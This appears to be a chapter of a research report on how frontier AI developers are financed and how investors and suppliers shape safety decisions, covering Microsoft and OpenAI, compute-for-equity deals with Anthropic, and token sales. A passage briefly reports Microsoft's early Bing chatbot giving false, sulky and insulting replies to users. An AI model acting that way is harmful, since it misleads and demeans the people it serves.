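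A strategic corporate investor is likely to be more intrusive than a venture fund. A venture fund needs to know whether a startup is succeeding. A company that builds the startup's model into its own products also needs to know how the model works, when the next version will arrive and who else will get it. Strebulaev and Wang (2022) report, in slides on their survey, that more than four in five corporate venture units had an investment committee of executives from the parent company. The people who approve an investment therefore often run the business that hopes to benefit from it.

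### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019–2026

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Its chief technology officer later testified that he had proposed a large investment to keep Microsoft competitive, despite early concerns about whether OpenAI's donors had agreed to a for-profit partnership (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told*).

The deal gave Microsoft a say over one of OpenAI's main safety promises. Under the "merge and assist" clause in its charter, OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and would help it instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the clause his top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to his notes, which The New Yorker obtained and Tech Brew summarises. Amodei now competes with OpenAI.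 OpenAI could still have slowed down by itself, but Microsoft could block its plan for ending a race. OpenAI has never invoked the clause, so nobody knows whether Microsoft would have used its veto.

In 2023 Microsoft committed another $10 billion, much of it in computing capacity. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents about the deal, described OpenAI as in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until Microsoft had recovered its capital and more. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report based partly on the companies' internal documents, puts Microsoft's total investment at $13.75 billion by October 2024 and cites a reported cap of $92 billion on its share of the profits. The cap was nearly seven times the investment, so it left Microsoft plenty to gain. Microsoft was also earning revenue from the partnership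 without waiting for those profits. It had recognised $9.5 billion by September 2025, according to an executive's deposition reported by Lopatto (2026), though it also had to pay for the data centres.

Microsoft had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology as well as to its profits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

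Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before OpenAI "attained AGI". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened, with AGI defined as AI that outperforms people at economically valuable work (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft would therefore lose its commercial claim just as the technology became most powerful. The clause also gave both companies a reason to misjudge whether OpenAI had attained AGI, because OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring it early, and Microsoft would lose its licence by agreeing.

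The companies then rewrote these terms twice within six months.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | The clause is gone |
| Microsoft's licence to the models | Technology from before AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
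| Cloud through which other companies can use OpenAI's models | Azure | Azure, until AGI | Any cloud, normally after a launch on Azure |

When OpenAI (2025) announced the October terms, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft could now use models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the announcement doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release some models for anyone to download, and to sell US national security agencies access to its models through any cloud. OpenAI needed a new contract to do these things, which suggests how much the old one had restricted it.

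The April terms ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The companies no longer have money at stake in how AGI is defined. But OpenAI has also given up, until at least 2033, its right to withhold its most powerful models from Microsoft.

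### Testing GPT-4 on the public

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government for its AI Safety Summit that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review and had put GPT-4 through the process.

Microsoft nevertheless tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the incident in court in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't think this model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to have procedures in place, and reliably followed, before models became more powerful. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4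 in India and confirmed it only after The New Yorker published an investigation, Madhyamam reports.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted alarming replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, and it isn't clear that GPT-4 generated them.

OpenAI itself didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, after what it described as six months of work on the model's behaviour. This delay protected the public less than it might have, because Microsoft had a copy of the model and was willing to use it. When a strategic investor has a licence to a developer's technology, a safety delay is fully effective only if the investor cooperates.

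OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Today (2023). Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023 anyway. Users soon received false, sulky and insulting replies. Microsoft quickly limited the chatbot's replies and needed several months of work before it could allow long conversations again.

Pressure also came from OpenAI's own leaders, which made them an unreliable check on Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati now runs a competing company, but she gave this evidence under oath. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach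 Hagey's reporting, adds that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also didn't tell them about the test in India.

### What the FTC found

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The cloud companies used these rights to different degrees. Reid Hoffman, who had covered OpenAI's salaries after Musk stopped paying, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft for more than three years. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in July 2024 as competition regulators took an interest.

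Some contracts also restricted how developers could sell their models. At least one effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud. This could hinder a cautious release, because a developer might want to offer a model only to its own customers for the first month and watch for misuse, but would need its partner's agreement to do so.

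The cloud companies also learned a lot about the developers. At least one saw weekly figures on a developer's revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on a developer's output. In internal documents, one cloud company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Some cloud companies and developers placed engineers in each other's teams, which one company called "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology.

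FTC staff were studying competition, so they didn't ask whether a partner had changed a decision about safety. They also removed many names and details to protect business secrets, which makes it hard to tell which company had which right. Two FTC commissioners partly dissented from the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The report is still the best evidence that Microsoft's rights over OpenAI weren't unique.

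### Corporate partners in other industries

The most favourable evidence on corporate investors comes from *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014), which compares startups backed by corporate funds with those backed only by ordinary venture funds. The corporate-backed startups were younger, riskier and less profitable, yet they produced more patents. The gap in patents remained when the study compared similar companies and followed changes over time. Corporate funds seemed to tolerate failure better and to know more about the technology, especially when the parent company worked in a related field.

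If this applies to AI, a strategic investor could be a good backer of slow, uncertain safety research. But patents measure invention rather than caution, and a parent company's expertise will help most with work the company understands and can use. Microsoft also invested in OpenAI directly, on a far larger scale than an ordinary corporate venture fund would.

A developer's bargaining position when it signs a deal also matters. In *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (2003), Lerner, Shane and Tsai examined 200 agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995. When the firms could raise little money on the stock market, they relied more on alliances with large companies and gave those companies more control. These alliances were less successful than others, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them if the market later improved.

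OpenAI's history looks similar in some ways. The company gave Microsoft a veto and exclusive rights when donors weren't offering the billions it wanted. Once many other investors wanted to fund it, OpenAI won back some of its freedom. The April 2026 agreement was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). However, the alliance was a huge commercial success, unlike many of those in the study. OpenAI also used its stronger position to gain access to other clouds, but the same negotiations removed the limit on Microsoft's access to AGI.

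A partner can also misuse what it learns. Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008), in *Swimming with Sharks*, studied corporate investments in startups in five US technology industries over 25 years. Startups accepted investors that might copy their technology when they needed money or manufacturing capacity that only large companies could supply, and when they could protect themselves through secrecy or by waiting until they were more mature. A frontier AI developer similarly needs computing power that few companies can supply, but it can't keep many secrets from a partner with a licence to its models. The danger for safety is that the partner becomes another competitor in the race. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently.

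A developer with several partners depends less on any one of them. Anthropic took money from both Amazon and Google, which compete in cloud services, and neither got the exclusive position that Microsoft had at OpenAI. Microsoft also committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

Some companies buy others to stop innovation that would compete with their own products. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tracked drug projects after one company bought another. Buyers were over a fifth less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own, especially when they faced little competition. The paper estimates that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions were made to shut down a future rival.

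An AI company that shut down a rival's model might make the world safer, or it might suppress a safer design that threatened its own sales. A minority shareholder usually can't shut down a model. Google has kept funding Anthropic even though Claude competes with Gemini. The danger would be greater if a partner bought the whole developer, and some companies acknowledged in documents they gave the FTC that this could happen.

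### Reputation against speed

A large partner might make a developer more careful because it has other businesses to protect. The software company, for example, gains $520 million from an early launch. If launching early adds a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost its other businesses $30 billion, its expected loss is $600 million, so it prefers to wait. A venture fund with the same stake has no other businesses at risk. If the chance of a scandal is only 1%, the software company's expected loss falls to $300 million, and it prefers to launch.

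Microsoft brought some caution to the partnership. It helped set up a safety board well before any law required one. Semafor describes Microsoft as historically a corporate leader in AI safety and ethics, and notes that it published a 27-page document on responsible AI in 2022. A young developer might have taken years to create similar procedures without a partner that sold software to banks and governments.

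Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to hurry in early 2023 because it was far behind Google in search. It told investors that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market would bring it $2 billion a year in revenue. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing at the time by saying, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Users do find faults that laboratories miss, but this is a better argument for publicly testing a chatbot that might insult people than a system that could do serious harm before anyone switched it off.

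Concern for its reputation led Microsoft to restrict the chatbot after users complained, but had not stopped the company from launching it. Reputation is also a weak safeguard against harms that customers can't see or trace to the company. A bank might drop Microsoft over an abusive chatbot, but it probably wouldn't notice if a rushed launch had left researchers less time to study a model's hidden goals.

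Microsoft bypassed the review board it had helped to create, so its case is stronger evidence that a strategic investor speeds up release than that it raises safety standards. But Microsoft was trying to catch up with a much larger rival. A partner that already dominated its market would have less to gain from an early launch and more to lose from a scandal.

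## Paying for computing power with shares

Microsoft supplied much of its 2023 investment in OpenAI as computing capacity, so OpenAI gave up part of its future profits in return for time on Microsoft's machines. Cloud companies and chip makers have since signed far larger deals that mix shares with compute. Anthropic's listing documents show what a developer can promise and receive in such deals.

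### Forms of the deal

In the simplest compute-for-equity deal, a startup gives a cloud company shares in exchange for cloud credits. For example, it might give 2% of its shares for $1 million of credits, which it can spend only on the cloud company's machines.

A supplier can also pay cash for shares while the developer signs a contract to buy from the supplier. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

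Some suppliers release the money they promise in steps, as their equipment arrives. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a deal in which the chip maker AMD will invest up to $5 billion, with the money becoming available as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones. Anthropic will run 2 gigawatts of these chips. A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of a nuclear reactor.

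Shares can also go from the supplier to the developer. A chip maker can give a developer a warrant, which is a right to buy the chip maker's shares later at a fixed price. The warrant can vest, or become usable, in steps as the developer buys chips. The developer may end up owning part of its supplier, while the supplier gets no claim on the developer's profits.

### One dollar's round trip

Suppose a cloud company buys $1 of new shares in a developer, which spends the dollar renting the cloud company's machines. Chips, buildings and electricity cost the cloud company 60 cents, so it makes 40 cents on the sale. It has effectively paid 60 cents for shares that would cost an ordinary investor a dollar.

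| What the shares turn out to be worth | Ordinary investor's gain or loss | Cloud company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | +$2.00 | +$2.40 |
| $1.00 | $0 | +$0.40 |
| $0.60 | −$0.40 | $0 |
| $0 | −$1.00 | −$0.60 |

The cloud company can therefore afford to pay more for the shares, or to back a riskier developer, but only if it has spare machines. If another customer would have paid $1 for the same capacity, the cloud company gave up a full dollar to get the shares and has no advantage. AI chips were scarce for much of 2026, so the real discount is probably smaller than 40 cents.

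A developer that pays for compute with shares gets it without taking on debt, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. The developer takes on more risk if it also promises to buy, say, $10 of compute over the next five years. If it needs only $6 worth, its shareholders pay for $4 of unused capacity. If the developer goes bankrupt, the cloud company loses its investment and its customer at the same time, and has to find another renter for the machines.

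These payments can make up much of a developer's costs. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Suppliers can also report gains on their shares in a developer long before they sell any. Nolan reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026.

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

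After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Amazon therefore can't vote against a safety delay itself, but an unrelated buyer of its shares generally could.

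The 12% cap on Amazon's stake is weaker than it looks because Amazon can waive it, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Amazon already owns more than 12%. Google can also waive its 14.99% cap.

Anthropic (2026) announced that seven technology companies bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, at the public price of $83 each. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. TSMC and the memory maker Micron supply the whole industry. The other five were already selling to Anthropic, in some cases through partners.

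Some of this money had already been promised. Google had offered Anthropic up to $20 billion on conditions that included revenue targets, and AMD's $5 billion depended on its chip milestones. Through these purchases, Google paid about $10 billion of its offer and AMD paid $2.5 billion, without Anthropic having to meet the conditions. Up to $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD remains conditional. The purchases reduced both suppliers' leverage over Anthropic, because they can't withhold money they have already paid.

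Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. It also leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to provide up to $42 billion of credit, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on that equipment. The credit is a loan rather than a payment for shares, but the money still goes back to Broadcom. Rijo reports that the interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, if Anthropic borrowed $1 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

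### The $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic's purchase contracts and leases total $900.9 billion and run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's bill. But it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz estimates it already held. Together, these sums could pay the first year's bill three times over. To pay the whole bill to 2030, Anthropic would need about $200 billion more from customers or investors, not counting what it needs to pay staff.

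How binding these promises are depends on the supplier.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
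| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | After a serious breach; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | With 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments even if it doesn't use the machines. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. If a supplier finishes building late, its payments are delayed too.

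### OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI put 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems into use. They never made the plan binding. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead, so its payments no longer depended on each new gigawatt coming into use.

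AMD gave OpenAI a warrant in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). The shares vest as OpenAI buys more chips and AMD's share price meets targets, so OpenAI in effect gets a discount that grows with its purchases. At $200 a share, the whole warrant would be worth about $32 billion, or an average of $5.3 billion per gigawatt.

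Deliveries have now begun. Colliander (2026) reports in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that AMD recorded a $1.1 billion cost in the third quarter of 2026 for this warrant and a similar one it gave Meta. If both companies earned all their shares, together they would own about a sixth of AMD. In November OpenAI also reserved 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years from TensorWave, a small cloud company, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. TensorWave operates 35 megawatts, so nearly all of that capacity still has to be built.

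The AMD deal probably rewards expansion more directly than Nvidia's investment does, because OpenAI earns AMD shares by buying more chips. Nvidia, as a shareholder, has a claim on OpenAI's profits, while the warrant gives AMD no such claim and no say in OpenAI's decisions. A developer can therefore have a strong financial reason to grow even when its supplier owns none of it.

### Whether these deals favour scale and speed

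One argument is that compute-for-equity deals push developers to build larger models, release them sooner and resist any pause. A developer that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them loses money whenever they sit idle. Milestones add to the pressure if the next payment arrives only when more chips are running. The supplier also gains when people use the developer's models more, because that raises the value of its shares in the developer and may bring it more business.

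Anthropic's filing supports part of this. In it, the company says "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But most of its customers can reduce their spending at short notice. Growth has also benefited Anthropic under these contracts. It spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later, because sales grew much faster than the bills it had agreed to in advance.

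#### Fixed bills and idle chips

During a safety delay, a developer can keep its chips in use by serving customers with the old model and testing the new one on spare machines. Under a fixed compute contract, the cost of safety research rises with customer demand. If the developer has paid for 100 units of compute and customers need only 70, its safety researchers can use the other 30 at almost no extra cost. If customers want 120 units, every unit the researchers use means turning away a sale or renting more at short notice.

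In 2026, demand for Anthropic's coding tool grew faster than the company could add capacity, Ojha wrote in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*. Rijo notes that the $5.0 billion of compute Anthropic rented at short notice in the third quarter cost significantly more than similar long-term capacity. Under those conditions, the obstacle to safety research is a shortage of chips, which long-term contracts will eventually relieve. The developer's managers decide whether safety teams get any of the new capacity. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute even as the company's total compute grew quickly.

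Cancellation rights weaken the argument about fixed bills, but not by much in the near term. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in an earlier version of the filing was conditional or open to cancellation, but only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year. Many of the conditions also concern the supplier, such as whether it can borrow enough to build a data centre. They might release Anthropic from a contract, but Anthropic couldn't rely on them if it chose to slow down.

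The contract with SpaceXAI gives Anthropic more room to slow down. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic also reserves some data-centre space early but delays ordering the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". A developer that wanted to keep the option of slowing down would sign contracts like these, though it would usually have to pay more for them.

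A developer could also rent out computing capacity it doesn't need, if its contracts allow that. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival Grok models, already rents machines to Anthropic. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that brought SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5% of its revenue. So a developer can recover a great deal of money from spare chips when other developers are short of them, but it would struggle to do so if demand fell across the industry. If a developer paused for safety and rented its chips to a competitor, the pause could also speed up the competitor's work.

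#### Milestones and deployment

AMD's milestones for Anthropic concern the delivery and deployment of AMD equipment. Anthropic could meet them without releasing a model, since it could use the equipment for research. Google's revenue targets come closer to rewarding speed, but Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion, in installments of $5 billion, as computing capacity reaches agreed levels. Accounts differ on who has to meet these targets. Zinner describes them as targets for Anthropic, while *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, describes them as targets for Amazon's deliveries. If the money depends only on Amazon delivering machines, a delayed model wouldn't hold it up. The capacity figures are redacted in the published contract.

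Google, Amazon and AMD together still offer Anthropic up to $27.5 billion, subject to conditions. That is about a ninth of the cash Anthropic had after its listing, by the estimates above, so losing it would hurt the company but wouldn't threaten its survival. Milestones should matter much more to a small developer that needs the next payment to keep operating.

#### What the supplier gains

Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion under their contract, which reduces Amazon's interest in how much Anthropic uses its machines. Below that level, extra use brings Amazon no extra income from compute. Amazon still needs Anthropic to earn enough to pay. Amazon also sells Claude through its own cloud service, and Anthropic pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales.

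But Amazon's shares are a larger interest than either. A 14.6% stake would be worth more than $200 billion at Anthropic's $1.6 trillion value after its first week of trading. An accident that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon over $20 billion, about twice what it receives from the minimum contract in an average year. A supplier with no shares would have less to lose. Owning shares may therefore make a supplier more careful about a disaster that investors would notice, but also more eager for growth.

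The suppliers' contracts give them rights over Anthropic by setting the conditions for further finance and the consequences of unpaid rent. As Zinner points out, having these rights doesn't mean that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The argument about scale and speed doesn't depend on such pressure, because a company that owes $70.7 billion within a year has its own reasons to keep selling.

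### Lucent, Nortel and the telecoms crash

Equipment makers have financed their own customers before. A 1996 US law opened local telephone markets to new companies, many of which had little revenue. Lucent and Nortel, the largest North American makers of telephone equipment, lent some of these companies money to buy their equipment. By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 24% of its annual revenue. Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion, or 10%.

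Investors then stopped funding the new telephone companies, and dozens went bankrupt. The equipment makers lost both their customers and the money they had lent them, just as the cloud company in the example would lose its customer and the value of its shares in that customer. Lucent's revenue fell from about $34 billion in its 2000 financial year to about $12 billion in 2002, and Nortel's fell from about $30 billion to under $11 billion over the same period. Bad loans caused only part of the decline, since healthy telephone companies also stopped buying equipment.

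The comparison with AI is weakest on demand. Telephone companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and most of it carried no traffic. Anthropic's customers wanted more capacity than it had, so supplier finance didn't create that demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have very profitable businesses outside AI and could survive the loss of their shares in Anthropic, whereas Lucent depended on the industry it was lending to.

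Other parts of the comparison are more worrying. Broadcom's $42 billion of credit for Anthropic is five times the total Lucent had promised, and it is debt, like Lucent's. Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion borrowed by a separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's smaller suppliers still have to raise the money to build. AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas unused fibre could still be put to use years later.

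Lucent's dealings with its customer Winstar also show how a supplier can take advantage of a customer's dependence. In 1998 Lucent agreed to provide Winstar with up to $2 billion of finance. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and its purchases from Lucent had looked like ordinary sales until its trustee sued. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need, often near the end of a quarter, so that Lucent could report higher sales. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Lucent to return $188 million. An AI supplier that behaved in the same way would push a developer to take more chips than it wanted, without mentioning safety.

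## Token sales

A developer that wants neither a supplier nor a venture fund as an owner can sell tokens to the public instead. A token is a digital asset that people trade on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. The first public sale of a new token is usually called an initial coin offering, or ICO. Almost no safety-focused developers have relied on token sales, so conclusions about this funding rest on theory, ventures with other aims, and one plan that OpenAI dropped.

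### What buyers get

A utility token buys a service. *Initial Coin Offerings and the Value of Crypto Tokens* (Catalini and Gans, 2018) models a startup that promises to accept only its own tokens as payment for its future product, so people who want the product compete for the tokens. The largest initial coin offering (ICO) of 2017 was for a utility token. Filecoin, which was building a data storage network, raised about $250 million by selling around 8% of its tokens, according to *A Theory of ICOs* (Chod and Lyandres, 2018).

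A governance token gives its holder a vote, for example on fees or on how a project spends its money. *Token vs Equity for Startup Financing* (2024) describes earlier theorists' finding that users who hold the votes can stop a platform from exploiting them, but that the platform then has no owner who would profit from paying newcomers to join.

A security token is in effect a share, because it pays its holder part of the profits. Whether a token is a security doesn't depend on what its seller calls it. In December 2017 the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that the initial coin offerings he had seen promoted involved the sale of securities.

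Most ICO buyers got no meaningful control rights, and many only hoped to resell at a higher price.

### Money before the product

Unlike venture funding, an initial coin offering (ICO) can bring in all the money at once, often based on a white paper describing a product that doesn't exist yet. Buyers can resell as soon as an exchange lists the token, and anyone can watch its price minute by minute.

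How much that price matters to a developer depends on whether it holds cash or its own tokens. Suppose two developers each spend $12 million a year and each have $36 million. The first holds cash, so it can operate for three years whatever happens to the token's price. Its buyers may be short-term traders, but they can't take the money back. The second holds its own tokens and sells some every month to pay its staff. If the price falls by 75%, it has nine months of funding left, and its own selling pushes the price down further. This developer depends on thousands of token buyers and has a strong reason not to alarm them by announcing, say, a six-month safety delay.

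Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to the developer. According to *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026), the token of Bittensor, an AI network, lost 10.9% in a day in November 2026 as money left the whole crypto market. AI can also cause such a fall. Bitcoin dropped about 10% in 24 hours on 3 December, partly because technology executives warned that AI threatened widely used cryptography, according to *LIVE* (Lyon, 2026). A safety-focused developer that keeps its savings in tokens could therefore lose much of its budget just as AI was becoming more dangerous.

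### The founder's share of the gains

The 2018 draft by Chod and Lyandres identifies a conflict between founders and token buyers. Unlike shares, which are a claim on a venture's profits, tokens are a claim on its revenue. After the sale, the founder pays the full cost of any further investment but gains only through retained tokens. The founder can also invest part of the proceeds and keep the rest as cash.

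Suppose a founder has sold 60% of the tokens and kept 40%. Each round of work on the system would add $10 million to the total value of the tokens. The first round costs $1 million, and each later round costs $2 million more than the last. The founder and buyers together would gain most from five rounds, which would cost $25 million and add $50 million. But the founder pays the full cost and gains only $4 million from each round, so the founder stops after the second, because the third would cost $5 million. The combined net gain is then $16 million instead of $25 million.

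The founder's incentive depends on the size of the sale. A founder who had sold only 8% of the tokens would gain $9.2 million from each round and do all five. A founder who had sold 60% of the company's shares instead of tokens would also do all five, because the shareholders would bear 60% of the cost of each round as well as taking 60% of the gains.

Shares don't solve the problem when the founder has to contribute effort, which investors can't share, and here tokens may do better. The published version of *A Theory of ICOs* concludes that founders who sell tokens produce too little but are less prone to work too little than founders with outside shareholders. It finds that tokens suit ventures that have low production costs, depend heavily on the founder and have fairly predictable payoffs. The 2018 draft had predicted that ICOs would suit ventures with highly uncertain payoffs, so the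 theory is sensitive to its assumptions. A frontier AI developer fits the published conditions badly, since it needs expensive compute to serve each customer and its payoff is highly uncertain.

The example also assumes that good work raises the token's price. If safety testing protects the public but doesn't change the price, the founder gains nothing from it, whether they kept 40% of the tokens or all of them, and the same problem arises with ordinary shares.

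Gan, Tsoukalas and Netessine (2021) study the risk that founders divert the proceeds of a token sale to themselves. In their model, this leads the firm to produce too little and destroys part of its value. The loss is smaller when the product is very profitable, because the founder has more to gain by making it. It is also smaller when tokens give holders a share of profits rather than only a claim on the product.

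Cong, Li and Wang study platforms that fund ongoing development by issuing new tokens. When the platform is short of money, issuing more tokens is costly for its owners, so they invest less than would be best for everyone, and their interests conflict with those of users. Rules written into a blockchain can help by holding the owners to their promises about how many tokens they will issue.

Money paid in advance might still help slow safety research, because a founder who already has the cash doesn't face the threat of losing funding, which discourages experiments in Manso's model. But a founder who has sold most of the tokens also gains little from late success, which Manso's best contract rewards. According to *Token vs Equity for Startup Financing*, ICOs have since moved back from the general public towards venture investors, who can limit such abuses by paying in stages. However, paying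 in stages also brings back the threat of losing funding.

### Which token issuers survived

The most useful evidence on how token issuers fared comes from *Initial Coin Offerings* (Howell, Niessner and Yermack, 2018), which examined more than 1,500 ICOs that together raised $12.9 billion to see which issuers hired more staff and avoided failure. Issuers did better if they disclosed more, committed themselves credibly to the project and showed signs of quality. Founders can show commitment by, for example, locking up their own tokens for several years.

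The study also found that listing a token on an exchange caused the issuer to employ more people later. Resale therefore seems to help the venture as well as the speculators, probably because buyers will pay more for a token they can sell. But jobs and survival don't measure caution, so a developer that hired quickly and released something reckless would count as a success.

Paul Momtaz's *Initial Coin Offerings* found that a major exchange delisted 21% of the tokens in its sample, and that highly visionary projects were more likely to fail. Investors seem to have expected this higher risk. Building safe superhuman AI is a highly visionary goal, so a safety-focused developer could struggle to keep token buyers.

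### OpenAI's plan for a $10 billion token sale

OpenAI considered an initial coin offering (ICO) while looking for money to replace donations. In mid-January 2018, by OpenAI's account, Musk agreed that it should raise $10 billion this way, using a for-profit subsidiary, and said this solved its long-term funding problem. The sum was 40 times what Filecoin had raised. Chod and Lyandres put the total for all ICOs in 2017 at $2–4 billion. Two months before Musk agreed to the plan, Brockman had noted that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018.

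On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects". In the message, which appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he didn't explain what they feared. Ten days later Musk withdrew his support, writing that the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with the ICO". OpenAI says it had also lost interest in the idea by then. The emails are a rare record of safety staff commenting on how a developer raises money, but they don't show whether the staff's concerns affected the decision.

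An email from March 2018 describes the abandoned plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which sounds like a utility token. OpenAI might have owed buyers computing capacity that its own researchers wanted. But $10 billion in cash would have let it go years without asking anyone for money. It might never have needed Microsoft's 2019 investment or had to accept the veto that came with it.

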